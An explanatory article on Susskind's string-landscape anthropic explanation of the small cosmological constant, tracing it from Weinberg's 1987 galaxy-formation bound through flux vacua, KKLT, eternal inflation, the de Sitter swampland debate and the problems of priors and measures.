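# Susskind's anthropic explanation of the cosmological constant

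## The cosmological constant problem and Weinberg's anthropic argument

The cosmological constant, written Λ, is the energy density of empty space. A positive Λ makes the expansion of the universe accelerate. Its measured value is positive but extremely small by the standards of particle physics, and physicists have no agreed explanation for this. In 2003, and at greater length in the book *The Cosmic Landscape* (2005), the Stanford physicist Leonard Susskind argued that string theory allows a vast number of vacua, meaning stable or long-lived lowest-energy states, each with its own particles, forces and value of Λ. In his view, observers can arise only in the rare vacua where Λ is small, so they find a small Λ.

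In 1987, Steven Weinberg, a particle physicist at the University of Texas, published the part of this argument that concerns observers. The part that concerns strings came later. Weinberg's argument requires only that Λ vary between regions of a larger whole, which physicists now call a multiverse, and does not explain why it varies.

### Vacuum energy

Albert Einstein introduced the cosmological constant in 1917 because he believed the universe was static and his new theory of gravity had no static solutions. He gave the vacuum just enough energy for its repulsion to balance the pull of matter, and dropped the idea after Edwin Hubble discovered that the universe expands.

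The repulsion comes from pressure. In general relativity, energy and pressure both gravitate, in the combination ρ + 3P, where ρ is energy density and P is pressure. For stars and galaxies, P is negligible. But the energy of a vacuum grows in proportion to its volume, so enlarging a region of vacuum takes energy, which means its pressure is negative and equal in size to its energy density. If ρ_V is the vacuum energy density (Λ up to a constant factor), then ρ + 3P = −2ρ_V, and gravity pushes outward.

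Quantum theory makes it hard to set ρ_V to zero by hand. Fields such as the electromagnetic field fluctuate even in empty space, and each wavelength of fluctuation contributes some energy. The sum over ever shorter wavelengths is infinite unless one cuts it off at some minimum wavelength. In *Anthropic predictions* (2004), the cosmologist Alexander Vilenkin uses the Planck length, about 10⁻³³ cm, below which the usual concepts of space and time no longer apply. The result is about 10⁹⁴ grams per cubic centimetre, roughly 120 orders of magnitude larger than the observed value of about 7 × 10⁻³⁰.

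That figure depends on the cutoff, and a sceptic may distrust an estimate that extends to the Planck length. Weinberg (1996), in *Theories of the Cosmological Constant*, gives a more conservative estimate. He counts only fluctuations below 100 GeV, a range the standard model of particle physics describes well, and still exceeds the observational limit by 56 orders of magnitude. The constant in Einstein's equations could cancel this contribution, but the two numbers would have to agree to 56 decimal places. Raphael Bousso's *TASI Lectures on the Cosmological Constant* (2007) similarly argue that the separate quantum contributions, though they have different signs, would cancel this closely only by an astonishing accident, because each is dozens of orders of magnitude too large.

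Before 1998 most particle physicists took all this as a sign that the true value was exactly zero, a belief that Vilenkin describes as almost universal. They looked, with little success, for a symmetry or dynamical mechanism that made it vanish. A tiny nonzero value would be harder to explain than zero, since the mechanism would have to cancel everything except a residue that happens to be close to today's density of matter. One popular idea was a field that adjusts itself until the vacuum energy disappears, but Weinberg found that every version he examined failed, because either the field settled down without forcing ρ_V to zero or it had no state in which to settle.

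### Selection by observers

Weinberg's alternative rests on an observation selection effect, a bias in what people observe that arises because observers exist only under certain conditions. For example, none of your ancestors died in childhood, although in most centuries a large share of children did. You would not exist if any of them had died young, so their survival over hundreds of generations is neither fantastic luck nor evidence that childhood used to be safe.

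Whether such an effect explains anything depends on how many cases there were to select from. Weinberg illustrates this with a fable about an astronaut whom NASA sends to a randomly chosen planet without life-support equipment. She lands and finds that she can breathe. If she is the only astronaut, she may reasonably infer that tolerable planets are common. If NASA sent a million, she can infer only that such planets are probably not much rarer than one in a million, since astronauts who landed on intolerable planets would not survive to make the inference. Weinberg (2000), in *The Cosmological Constant Problems*, draws the same lesson from the Earth's distance from the Sun. It would be amazing that this distance suits liquid water if the Earth were the only planet, but it is common sense if there are vast numbers of planets at all sorts of distances. An anthropic explanation of Λ likewise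 makes sense if, and only if, there are very many regions with different values.

### The 1987 bound

What would a larger Λ do to observers? It has little direct effect on chemistry or biology. Its effect is on galaxies.

Galaxies grew from slight unevenness in the early universe. A region a little denser than average draws in more matter until it stops expanding and collapses under its own gravity. Cosmic expansion works against this by thinning matter out, so that its density drops to an eighth when distances double. The density of vacuum energy, by contrast, stays constant, so a positive ρ_V, however small, eventually exceeds the density of matter. From then on, its repulsion separates matter faster than gravity can gather it. Galaxies that have already formed survive, but a universe with no galaxies by then will never have any.

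For a spherical region of matter without pressure the threshold is exact. Let R be the region's radius, ρ the density of matter inside it and G Newton's constant. The rate of expansion obeys

(dR/dt)² = (8πG/3)(ρR² + ρ_V R²) − K,

where K is a constant that measures how strongly gravity binds the region. As R increases, the matter term ρR² falls off as 1/R while the vacuum term grows as R². Their sum therefore dips to a minimum, which occurs when ρ has dropped to 2ρ_V. If K is large enough, the right-hand side reaches zero before or at the dip, the expansion halts, and the region falls back on itself. If K is too small, the region coasts through the dip and the vacuum energy carries it away for good. Since K is proportional to the region's initial excess of density, the requirement becomes

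δ ≥ (729ρ_V / 500ρ̄)^(1/3).

Here δ is the fractional overdensity of the region at recombination, about 380,000 years after the big bang, when the cosmic gas became transparent. A δ of 0.001 means the region was 0.1% denser than average. The mean matter density at recombination is ρ̄, and ρ_V is the vacuum energy density. Rearranged, the condition limits ρ_V to (500/729)ρ̄δ³, so doubling δ raises the limit eightfold.

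One can estimate a limit on vacuum energy by requiring that its density not exceed that of matter when the earliest galaxies formed. Astronomers date distant objects by redshift, z, where 1 + z is the factor by which the universe has expanded since the object emitted its light. Matter was then (1 + z)³ times as dense as it is today. When Weinberg wrote, the most distant known galaxies had redshifts of about 4.5, which gives a limit of 5.5³, or about 170 times today's matter density. His fuller calculation raised this about threefold, to roughly 500, because a galaxy that had finished collapsing by redshift 4.5 must have stopped expanding well before that, when matter was denser. To prevent the galaxy from forming, vacuum energy would have to dominate at that earlier time.

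Even 500 is cautious, because some galaxies may have formed earlier than any that astronomers had seen. Weinberg therefore called his result "a lower bound on the anthropic upper bound", a phrase that Vilenkin quotes. By 2004 observers had found galaxies near redshift 10, which raised the limit to about 4,000 times the matter density. The limit on negative values is tighter. Negative vacuum energy attracts, so the universe collapses before life has time to evolve unless the magnitude of ρ_V is less than roughly today's matter density.

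A limit of 500, or even 4,000, times the matter density is an enormous improvement on an error of 120 orders of magnitude. But observations already required ρ_V to be no more than about four times the matter density. If every value up to the bound were equally likely, the chance of a value that small would be only about one in a hundred or one in a thousand.

### What Weinberg said in 1987 and 1989

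The abstract of Weinberg's 1987 paper, *Anthropic bound on the cosmological constant*, is more cautious than the common account, in which he predicted a small positive Λ and astronomers then found it. Weinberg calls the bound "quite large". He writes that a Λ within one or two orders of magnitude of it would help with two puzzles of the time, the missing mass in the universe and the universe's apparent age, but that galaxy counts might already exclude such a value. If they did, he concludes, "anthropic considerations do not explain the smallness of the cosmological constant".

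Edwin Loh's 1986 counts put the vacuum's share of the critical density (the total density that makes space flat) at about 0.1, with wide error bars. Weinberg later recalled that this seemed too small for an anthropic explanation, so there was suspicion from the start that the proposal had failed.

Weinberg's 1989 review of the cosmological constant problem, in *Reviews of Modern Physics*, comes closer to a forecast. In a passage reproduced by Vilenkin, Weinberg writes that if the anthropic principle accounts for the smallness of Λ, one would expect a vacuum energy of 10 to 100 times the present matter density, "because there is no anthropic reason for it to be any smaller". This prediction is conditional, and its range lies above the value astronomers later measured, but it contains the essential idea that if the existence of observers is the only limit on Λ, then Λ should not lie very far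 below that limit.

### From a bound to a prediction

Vilenkin distinguishes anthropic bounds from anthropic predictions. An anthropic bound is the range of a quantity outside which no observers could exist. It can explain a good deal, but no measurement could contradict it, because there would be no one to measure a value outside the range. An anthropic prediction is a probability distribution for the value that a typical observer would measure. Testing it requires the extra assumption that we are typical, which Vilenkin calls the principle of mediocrity. If the value we measure falls outside the central 95% of the distribution, that is evidence against the theory.

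The distribution is a product of two factors:

P(ρ_V) ∝ P_prior(ρ_V) × n_obs(ρ_V).

The prior distribution, P_prior, describes how often each value of ρ_V occurs before accounting for observers. The second factor, n_obs, is the number of observers who arise where ρ_V has that value. A value may be rare among observers because few regions have it or because those regions contain few observers.

The usual argument for estimating the prior without a theory of the multiverse is that the prior's overall shape hardly matters. Observers can exist only in a fraction of the possible values, between 10⁻⁶⁰ and 10⁻¹²⁰ of the full range, and almost any smooth distribution is nearly flat over so narrow an interval. The argument does need zero to be an unremarkable value, since a distribution that vanished or rose sharply at exactly zero would not be flat nearby. Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg defend this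 assumption in their 1997 preprint, *Likely Values of the Cosmological Constant*, with a comparison to the temperatures of Antarctic ice. The distribution of those temperatures must vanish at absolute zero and at the melting point, but nobody would expect it to do anything peculiar at zero degrees Fahrenheit. As far as known physics goes, ρ_V = 0 is similarly unremarkable, just the value at which unrelated large numbers happen to cancel. The argument looked reasonable in 1997, though Vilenkin himself doubts that it carries over to string vacua.

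A flat prior gives equal weight to equal intervals of ρ_V, so a hundred times as many regions have values between 0 and 100 as between 0 and 1. The prior therefore raises the expected value, while the need for galaxies lowers it, and a typical observer should find a value that balances the two effects. Vilenkin made a rough estimate of this value in 1995. He reasoned that most galaxies should lie in regions where vacuum energy begins to dominate at about the time galaxies form. If that time is redshift 1, when matter was 2³ times as dense as it is now, ρ_V should be about eight times the present matter density.

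### The calculation of Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg

Martel and colleagues replaced this estimate with a full distribution. Their model begins at recombination with a dense spherical core inside a shell that is just underdense enough to compensate. The core collapses if it meets the condition on δ given above, and part of the shell then falls in after it. They assumed that the strengths of the initial fluctuations follow a bell curve. They took the curve's width from the COBE satellite's measurements of the cosmic microwave background, using the standard cold dark matter model to extend those measurements down to the scale of galaxies. For each ρ_V, they then added up the matter that collapses to get the fraction of all matter that ends up in galaxies.

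That fraction stands in for the number of observers. Nobody knows how many astronomers a galaxy produces, but the calculation doesn't require that number. Once a clump has collapsed, its later history of stars, planets and life is practically independent of ρ_V, so the number of astronomers per unit of galactic mass is the same everywhere and cancels out of the probabilities. Choosing how large a clump must be to count is more delicate. Small clumps lose the heavy elements that exploding stars throw out, and planets need those elements. Since nobody knew the minimum size, Martel and colleagues tried several. They measured size by the region from which a clump gathers its matter, using 1 megaparsec (about 3.3 million light years) for the bright inner part of a galaxy like ours and 2 or 3 megaparsecs for larger systems.

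The resulting distribution is broad, with 5th and 95th percentiles at 0.02 and 3.7 times the mean ρ_V that observers measure. About 18% of observers measure a value below a tenth of the mean, and fewer than 3% measure one below a hundredth.

Martel and colleagues then compared this range with the data. Several lines of evidence already pointed to a positive Λ; in 1995 Jeremiah Ostriker and Paul Steinhardt had argued that vacuum energy supplies about 65% of the critical density. The values that observations favoured were between 0.01 and 0.04 of the mean for the smallest of the three scales, and between 0.03 and 0.15 for the largest. They overlapped with the lower end of the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, though barely for the smallest scale. Martel and colleagues called the result encouraging, which is fair, though the match was not close.

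They also said that if better measurements showed ρ_V to be more than two orders of magnitude below the average, the anthropic argument would not explain its smallness. Weinberg (2005) recalls in *Living in the Multiverse* that the editor of the *Astrophysical Journal* objected to publishing anthropic calculations, so the three had to argue that the article offered a strong reason to abandon the anthropic explanation if Λ proved too small.

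### The supernova measurement

In 1997 and 1998, two independent groups observing distant supernovae found strong evidence that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The simplest explanation was a cosmological constant of about 2.3 times the present matter density, or about 70% of the critical density, which shocked the particle physicists who had expected it to be zero. Measurements of the microwave background and galaxy clustering soon supported this explanation.

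The measured value was encouraging for the anthropic argument, though it was on the low side. Vilenkin puts the median of the predicted distribution at about 20 times the observed value, which means the observed value is low but still inside the 95% range. Weinberg used the distribution from the 1997 preprint to put the chance that an observer finds a value as low as ours at 5% to 12%, depending on the estimated strength of the initial fluctuations; later recalculations have revised the figure. Taken alone, a result with a probability of one in ten or one in twenty is mild evidence against a theory.

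The anthropic argument looks better when compared with the alternatives. Straightforward quantum estimates missed by 56 to 120 orders of magnitude, and the hoped-for symmetry would have given zero. The anthropic argument allowed for a detectable Λ and came within a factor of about 20. A much smaller value, which was then still possible, would have refuted it. The argument also makes sense of a coincidence that the discovery of Λ revealed. Matter thins as the universe expands while the density of vacuum energy stays constant, so the two densities are comparable during only one epoch of cosmic history, and we live in it. If typical observers live where vacuum energy begins to dominate around the time galaxies form, and do not live many billions of years after their own galaxy formed, they should expect the two densities to be roughly similar.

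None of this shows that other regions exist. Martel and colleagues stated that a value of Λ far below the average would have refuted the explanation, but that a likely value cannot confirm it, because astronomers can observe only one region. The possible sources of a varying Λ they listed included chaotic inflation, in which our big bang is one of infinitely many expanding regions, and Sidney Coleman's proposal that wormholes in quantum gravity let the constants of nature take every possible value. They thought fundamental physics would have to settle which of these, if any, describes the real world.

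## Susskind's landscape of string theory vacua

Susskind's 2003 lecture, *The Anthropic Landscape of String Theory*, proposes string theory as the source of a varying Λ. His argument has four premises:

1. String theory has an enormous number of vacua, and their values of Λ lie so close together that some are as small as the one we measure.
2. Some cosmological process creates regions of space in these vacua, including the rare ones with a small Λ.
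3. Observers arise only where Λ is small, since a large Λ keeps galaxies from forming.
4. Nothing else singles out our vacuum.

If these premises hold, observers will always find a small Λ, and no law of physics has to make it small. Susskind took the premise about observers from Weinberg and added a source of vacua and a process that populates them. Physicists still dispute both additions.

### Extra dimensions and fluxes

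String theory describes particles as tiny vibrating strings. Its equations work only in ten dimensions, or eleven in the related M-theory. We see four (three of space and one of time), so the other six or seven must be curled up too small for us to notice. Quantities called moduli describe their size and shape. Moduli can change from place to place, so they behave like fields, and each combination of their values has some potential energy.

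Susskind pictures this energy as the altitude of a terrain. A vacuum is the bottom of a valley, where the moduli settle, and its altitude is the value of Λ there. He calls the whole set of vacua the landscape. In 2003 the part that string theorists understood best was a flat plain at altitude zero, where supersymmetry holds exactly, so every particle has a partner of the same mass. Our world cannot be on the plain, because we see no such partners and Λ is not zero. Many string theorists hoped to find a single valley elsewhere, or a handful, that matched our world.

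Susskind thought that a vacuum with a cosmological constant (Λ) as close to zero as ours would be an absurd accident unless string theory had vacua at almost every value of Λ. He therefore expected that anyone who found one such vacuum would find a huge number. This inference assumes that no undiscovered mechanism pushes Λ towards zero, but his opponents hoped to find one.

Bousso and Polchinski (2000), in *Quantization of Four-form Fluxes and Dynamical Neutralization of the Cosmological Constant*, had already shown how so many valleys might arise from flux, a field that threads the curled-up dimensions much as a magnetic field threads a coil of wire. Susskind explains the idea with a universe that has only one dimension of space. An electric field in that universe keeps the same strength until it meets a charge, and each electron changes it by one fixed unit. The field's energy grows as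 the square of its strength, so empty space has a different energy for each whole number of units. In string theory, each flux also comes in whole numbers of units, and membranes change it as electrons change the electric field.

The number of fluxes depends on the shape of the extra dimensions. If seven of them form seven circles, there are 35 ways to choose three circles for a flux to wrap. The more complicated shapes with which physicists try to reproduce the known particles allow hundreds. The vacuum energy is then

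Λ = Λ₀ + Σ cᵢnᵢ²,

where Λ₀ is the energy without any flux, nᵢ is the number of units of the i-th flux, and the constants cᵢ depend on the extra dimensions. Every flux adds positive energy, so if Λ₀ is large and negative, the fluxes can nearly cancel it.

A single flux cannot cancel Λ₀ precisely enough. In Planck units, where the Planck density is 1, the observed Λ is about 10⁻¹²⁰, while the steps from one flux are no smaller than about 10⁻⁷⁵ even in the most favourable case that Bousso and Polchinski considered. With many fluxes of unrelated strengths, the possible totals lie closer together. Bousso and Polchinski represent each combination of fluxes as a point on a grid with one dimension per flux. The combinations that cancel Λ₀ almost exactly lie in a thin spherical shell, and in a hundred dimensions even a very thin shell can contain grid points.

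For a simpler estimate, suppose that the vacua are spread evenly over the Planck range, from about zero to 1, and that the window of acceptable values is 10⁻¹²⁰ wide. If each flux has 10 possible settings, 100 fluxes give 10¹⁰⁰ vacua. The expected number in the window is 10¹⁰⁰ × 10⁻¹²⁰ = 10⁻²⁰, so almost certainly no vacuum falls in it. With 500 fluxes there are 10⁵⁰⁰ vacua, of which about 10³⁸⁰ fall in the window.

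The answer depends strongly on the number of settings per flux. With 16 settings each instead of 10, 100 fluxes would give about 10¹²⁰ vacua, enough to expect one or two in the window. In Bousso and Polchinski's own calculation, about 100 fluxes are also enough if the charges that set the step size are around a fortieth in Planck units. If some of the extra dimensions are unusually large, the charges are smaller and as few as four fluxes are enough.

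The scheme requires no tuning, but Bousso and Polchinski acknowledged that it has a gap, because they treated the extra dimensions as rigid. Fluxes actually push on the moduli, which might never settle into a valley. Bousso and Polchinski's starting point is also far from the plain, so the usual tools of supersymmetry cannot keep the approximations under control. The sum shows what string theory could do if the moduli stayed fixed.

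### The KKLT construction

In *de Sitter Vacua in String Theory* (2003), Kachru, Kallosh, Linde and Trivedi proposed a two-step method for holding the moduli in place. Physicists call it KKLT, from the authors' initials.

The first step produces an anti-de Sitter vacuum, which has negative Λ. Fluxes fix the shape of the six curled-up dimensions but not their total volume. Quantum effects that weaken exponentially as the volume grows then fix the volume by giving the potential energy a minimum, where the energy is negative. The second step adds an anti-D3-brane, an object that fills ordinary space, sits at a point in the extra dimensions and contributes positive energy. Normally it would contribute so much that the minimum would vanish and the extra dimensions would expand without limit. KKLT therefore place it at the end of a long throat, where the warping of space reduces its energy exponentially.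 The small remaining energy raises the minimum just above zero without removing the barrier around it. The result is a de Sitter vacuum, which has positive Λ.

In KKLT's worked example, a measure of the volume settles at about 113, and it must be much larger than 1 for the approximations to hold. KKLT did not produce a vacuum with the observed Λ. Fluxes change only in whole units, so they could adjust the vacuum energy only in steps, though they thought the steps might be fine enough in a space with many places for flux. The 2003 case for the landscape combined KKLT's method for making a de Sitter vacuum with Bousso and Polchinski's reason to expect a great many of them.

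Susskind called the KKLT vacua "jury-rigged, Rube Goldberg contraptions" that could hardly have fundamental significance. This did not trouble him, because "in an anthropic theory simplicity and elegance are not considerations". In his view, a vacuum only needs to permit galaxies and complex chemistry and have a good chance of forming somewhere. He also concluded from KKLT that nothing in string theory seems to force Λ back to zero once supersymmetry breaks.

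Others had reached a similar picture without fluxes. Schellekens (2006), in *The Landscape "avant la lettre"*, translated an inaugural speech he had given in Dutch at the University of Nijmegen in 1998. He argued in the speech that string theory is a single theory with a huge number of vacua, and that ours is one of those that allow intelligent life. He reasoned that if a calculation produced a unique vacuum without reference to observers, that vacuum's suitability for life would be an inexplicable coincidence. He used the Dutch word for a mountain range to describe what Susskind later called the landscape.

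Schellekens's speech was about the standard model of particle physics and does not mention Λ. He recalls that he knew of Weinberg's argument by then, but a tuning of 120 orders of magnitude seemed "too absurd to even consider", because nothing he knew suggested that there could be so many vacua. The flux calculations later suggested that there could be.

### Vacuum decay and eternal inflation

A list of possible vacua explains nothing unless the vacua exist somewhere. Susskind's proposed process for producing them depends on de Sitter vacua eventually decaying.

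In the KKLT model, the potential energy falls to zero as the volume of the extra dimensions goes to infinity. A vacuum with positive Λ therefore always has a lower-energy state beyond the surrounding barrier, and the moduli can tunnel through to it. KKLT calculated that this takes far longer than the roughly 10¹⁰ years since the big bang. For a Λ like ours, the lifetime is roughly e to the power 10¹²², a number so large that the unit of time hardly matters.

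Susskind was glad that the lifetime is finite. In de Sitter space, expansion carries distant regions away so fast that their light never reaches the observer. The boundary of what the observer can ever see is a horizon, which has a temperature and a finite entropy S, like the horizon of a black hole. A system with finite entropy that lasts forever will return close to every earlier state, after a recurrence time of about e^S. In an eternal de Sitter universe, chance fluctuations would therefore keep recreating habitable conditions, but most of these would not match what we observe. Susskind's example is a universe like ours but with a cosmic microwave background at 10 degrees above absolute zero instead of 3. Such a universe has more entropy, so it would arise by chance far more often than ours.

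Decay prevents a recurrence if it happens soon enough, and Susskind gives a general argument that it does. The moduli can fluctuate to the top of the valley wall and roll down the other side. The expected time for this is about e^(S − S₁), where S₁ is the entropy at the top. Since S₁ is positive, this time is always shorter than the recurrence time.

Decay starts in one place, where a small bubble of new vacuum appears. The bubble's wall expands at almost the speed of light, but the old vacuum around it keeps inflating so fast that the bubbles typically never collide and never use it up. This is eternal inflation, which Linde, a KKLT coauthor, had described years earlier. If Λ is positive inside a bubble, that region inflates too and produces bubbles of its own.

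In Bousso and Polchinski's model, crossing a bubble wall lowers one flux by one unit. Bubbles within bubbles trace random paths across the grid of flux combinations, and every combination with positive Λ below the starting point occurs somewhere. An earlier proposal by Brown and Teitelboim used a single flux with tiny steps, so the long wait between bubbles would dilute all matter and leave each region empty. Bousso and Polchinski's model addresses this problem because, with many fluxes, the last step can be large. The parent region then has a high Λ and a high temperature, which pushes the field responsible for ordinary inflation away from its minimum. After the last bubble forms, the field rolls back and fills the new region with matter and radiation. This requires a field with a suitably flat potential, which Bousso and Polchinski assumed rather than derived.

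Susskind pointed out the main weakness of this cosmology. A single observer who passes from vacuum to vacuum will very probably never enter a habitable one. A habitable vacuum is likely to appear only when all of space is considered, and all but one of the bubbles lie beyond any given observer's horizon. Work on black holes had convinced him that no ordinary quantum description covers both sides of a horizon at once. He found the picture tempting but wrote that there cannot be "any firm basis" for this kind of anthropic cosmology until physicists know how to combine what different observers see. This caveat is serious because the explanation depends on regions that the theory cannot yet describe.

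### From the lecture to the book

Susskind introduced the lecture as a set of "educated guesses". He did not calculate a distribution for Λ or estimate how many observers each vacuum contains, and he said that counting vacua would not be enough without a better understanding of cosmology. The lecture therefore gives Weinberg's selection effect a possible physical setting but does not make its prediction more precise.

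*The Cosmic Landscape: String Theory and the Illusion of Intelligent Design* presents the argument to general readers. Susskind distinguishes the landscape, a set of possibilities, from what he calls the megaverse, the regions that actually exist. He applies the same reasoning to other features of physics that seem fine-tuned for life, and argues that a landscape and a megaverse together make a designer unnecessary. His tone in public was also bolder than in the lecture. He said "the theory is going to win" in *The Landscape*, on the website Edge.

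### Do de Sitter vacua exist?

Banks, Dine and Gorbatov, at Santa Cruz, replied to Susskind within the year in *Is There A String Theory Landscape?* They accepted that string theory probably has many vacua with negative Λ. Supersymmetry makes the calculations for these vacua reliable, and each should have an equivalent description as a quantum theory without gravity, which would give a rigorous test. Banks and his colleagues found no comparable support for vacua with positive Λ.

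The most basic objection from Banks and colleagues is that the valleys may not all belong to one theory. In ordinary quantum theory, all the valleys of one potential do. Banks and colleagues argue that gravity is different, because conditions at great distances help to define the theory. Two valleys of the same approximate potential might therefore belong to different theories, or to none, and then no bubble could lead from one to the other. They also doubted KKLT's approximations, which hold only if one contribution to the energy is extremely small, as it is for a tiny fraction of flux choices. KKLT's answer is, in effect, that there are so many choices that even a tiny fraction of them is a large number.

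Another objection is that a de Sitter vacuum may tunnel towards a valley with negative Λ, in which case the new region collapses in a big crunch, where the equations break down. Banks and colleagues suspect that such crunches cannot occur in a consistent theory. If they are right and every de Sitter vacuum can reach every other, a single vacuum that could decay into a crunch might make the whole set inconsistent. In the lecture Susskind assumed that these transitions do not occur. Banks and colleagues report his later reply, that some observers never come into contact with the crunch and can treat it as they would a black hole. They answered that nobody can rely on this without a theory of the singularity. Their objections leave the existence of the vacua unproved but do not rule them out.

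In 2018 Cumrun Vafa of Harvard and colleagues proposed the stronger de Sitter conjecture, which holds that wherever the potential V is positive, its slope is at least a fixed multiple of its height (|∇V| ≥ cV, where c is a positive number of order one). A valley floor has no slope, so under this conjecture it could never lie above zero. A later refinement allows flat spots with positive V, but only unstable ones such as hilltops. Theories that break such rules belong to what Vafa calls the swampland, the set of theories that look consistent on their own but not when combined with quantum gravity.

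The conjecture is unproven, although some authors treat it as settled. *Qualitative Analysis of Cosmological Models Using Dynamical System Perspective* (2026) calls the lack of a consistent de Sitter vacuum in string theory well known, whereas *Supersymmetry, Supergravity and Non-Perturbative Dynamics of Gauge Theories* (2026) treats the consistency of KKLT's ingredients as still under investigation.

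In CERN Courier's 2023 interview *Lost in the landscape*, Susskind said that he did not understand the argument, since "the world looks very much like de Sitter space". That observation does not rule out the conjecture, because the universe could look much the same today if dark energy is a field rolling slowly downhill, as the conjecture would require. But the conjecture does not explain why the energy of such a field is so small, so the original problem remains.

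Explicit examples are a better reply. McAllister, Moritz and colleagues (2024), in *Candidate de Sitter Vacua*, were the first to combine all of KKLT's ingredients in fully specified extra dimensions. They constructed more than 100 million flux vacua and found 33,371 compactifications with a suitable throat and a single anti-D3-brane. In five of these, the brane raises the valley's energy above zero and all the moduli stay fixed. The calculation leaves out some corrections that nobody can yet compute in full, and it is unclear whether the fluxes in these spaces may take odd values. McAllister and colleagues therefore call the five vacua "candidates", and *Brief overview of Candidate de Sitter Vacua* (2025) also does not claim a proof.

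The candidates' vacuum energies are far larger than the observed Λ. *TASI Lectures on de Sitter Vacua* (2025) lists two of them, with energies of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ and 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ in Planck units, more than 100 orders of magnitude too large. This is expected, because a random search would need roughly 10¹²⁰ attempts to find a value as small as ours. If the five candidates remain de Sitter vacua once the missing corrections are included, they will be counterexamples to the claim that such vacua are impossible, but they cannot show that the values of Λ are densely packed near zero.

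Baykara, Tomasiello and Vafa (2025), in *Counting AdS Vacua*, studied how the number of anti-de Sitter vacua grows as smaller values of |Λ| are allowed. In some families a plain count grows exponentially, but many of those vacua have large numbers of light fields and contribute very little when each vacuum is weighted by the volume of the space over which its light fields can vary. The weighted count grows only as a power, |Λ|⁻ᵇ, with b between 2/3 and 14/5 in the four-dimensional cases they worked out.

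Even a power law can leave many vacua. Those exponents would give between 10⁸⁰ and 10³³⁶ of them down to a |Λ| of 10⁻¹²⁰. But in these examples the extra dimensions are about as large as the radius of curvature of the visible ones, so the examples do not resemble our world. Baykara and colleagues speculate that positive values follow a similar law. The density of vacua would then rise steeply towards Λ = 0, which would make small values plentiful but would undermine the flat prior distribution in Weinberg's prediction. They do not say how to turn such a count into probabilities.

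Susskind has also become more cautious about string theory. In the CERN Courier interview he distinguished "String theory" with a capital S, a precise and exactly supersymmetric structure, from a looser family of string-inspired ideas. He was 100% confident that the precise theory does not describe our world, and he called the landscape a guess about what an expanded theory might contain. He still considered a diverse landscape in an extremely large universe the best available explanation, but he acknowledged that it could be wrong and said that in 20 years nobody had found a way to confirm it precisely. More recently he has said that physicists need to start over.

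Peter Woit, a long-standing critic of string theory, discusses an interview along the same lines in *Susskind: String Theory is Not the Theory of the Real World*. As Woit reads it, Susskind now argues only that an anthropic explanation of Λ is possible if the true equations of physics have a vast number of solutions. Since nobody knows those equations, the argument, on this reading, no longer rests on string theory. This is a fair description of the change. Without a theory known to have the vacua, Susskind's position is close to Weinberg's in 1987, that the explanation works if Λ varies, though Susskind has a detailed example of how it might vary, which Weinberg lacked.

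## Whether the explanation can be tested

Weinberg and Susskind explain why observers would find a small Λ if Λ varies from region to region. Testing this against the measured value requires a probability for each possible value, and neither string theory nor the existence of galaxies supplies one. In *A critical analysis of cosmological typicality and the anthropic principle*, Dàvila (2026) identifies four assumptions in Weinberg's calculation: Λ varies across a multiverse, the number of observers is proportional to the number of galaxies, all values that permit life are equally common, and we are typical observers. Predictions in an infinite multiverse also require a measure, a rule for assigning probabilities when every kind of observer occurs infinitely often.

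### The prior distribution

Weinberg's flat prior depends on a smooth distribution, and Vilenkin doubts that string vacua provide one. In Bousso and Polchinski's grid of fluxes, two vacua with almost the same Λ usually have very different combinations of fluxes, so different chains of bubbles lead to them. The rate at which bubbles form depends exponentially on the details of each step, so one vacuum may be enormously more common than another with nearly the same Λ.

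How much this matters depends on the spread of the rates compared with the number of vacua. If the range that permits galaxies contains 10³⁸⁰ vacua and their rates differ by a factor of a million, every small interval of Λ contains a representative mix of common and rare vacua, so the average rate is flat across the range. If the rates differ by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, a single vacuum could outweigh all the others combined, and its Λ could lie anywhere in the range. *Predicting the cosmological constant with the scale-factor cutoff measure* (De Simone, Guth and colleagues, 2008) cites studies of simplified landscapes in which the flat prior holds for a wide class of models. These studies give the flat prior some support, but nobody has calculated the rates for the vacua of string theory.

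Dàvila objects more generally that equal weights for all life-permitting values may have no physical justification, and that other priors would give other predictions. If each factor of ten in Λ were equally common, for example, as many regions would have values between a thousandth and a hundredth of ours as between one and ten times ours, and the same would be true of every smaller factor of ten, without end. Most observers would then measure a Λ indistinguishable from zero, and ours would look surprisingly large. Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg used their Antarctic ice example to argue that such a prior requires something special about Λ = 0. String theory might contain something of the kind, since the count of anti-de Sitter vacua by Baykara and colleagues rises steeply towards zero.

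### The measure problem

Even with an agreed prior, the fraction of observers who find a given Λ may have no definite value if there are infinitely many observers, because a fraction of an infinite set depends on the order of counting. For example, half of the whole numbers are even when counted in the usual order, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. But the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, with two odd numbers for each even one, also includes every whole number exactly once, and only a third of its entries are even.

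Eternal inflation produces infinitely many regions of every kind, with no natural order in which to count them. Cosmologists usually impose an order with a clock. They count only the observers who arise before some cutoff time, calculate the fraction in each kind of region, and then let the cutoff go to infinity. The resulting fractions depend on which clock they use. The multiverse grows so fast that most of its volume at any time has only just formed, so a small change in where the cutoff falls changes which observers are counted.

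Counting observers by ordinary time, measured by a clock carried along with each region, gives an absurd result. De Simone and colleagues calculate that observers who evolved a billion years faster than we did would have about e to the power 10⁶⁰ times as much space in which to arise. Unless such rapid evolution is almost infinitely unlikely, nearly all observers evolved early. They would measure a microwave background at 2.9 degrees above absolute zero, whereas we measure 2.73. Cosmologists call this the youngness paradox.

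De Simone and colleagues measure time by the expansion of space. Under their scale-factor cutoff, a region is no longer counted once space there has stretched by a fixed total factor. This nearly removes the bias towards early observers. The space available to observers who see 2.73 degrees is about 0.8 times the space available to those who see 2.9. The cutoff also gives less weight to a large Λ, because exponential expansion then starts early and soon reaches the cutoff, leaving less time for observers to evolve.

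They assumed a flat prior, a minimum galaxy mass of 10¹² Suns, and a delay of five billion years between a galaxy's formation and the first measurement of Λ. The resulting distribution strongly suppresses values more than about ten times ours. For negative Λ, the result depends on whether observers can arise while a universe is collapsing. Our value lies within two standard deviations of the mean if they can, and within one if they can't. The fit stayed good when they changed the delay to three or seven billion years or reduced the minimum mass a hundredfold.

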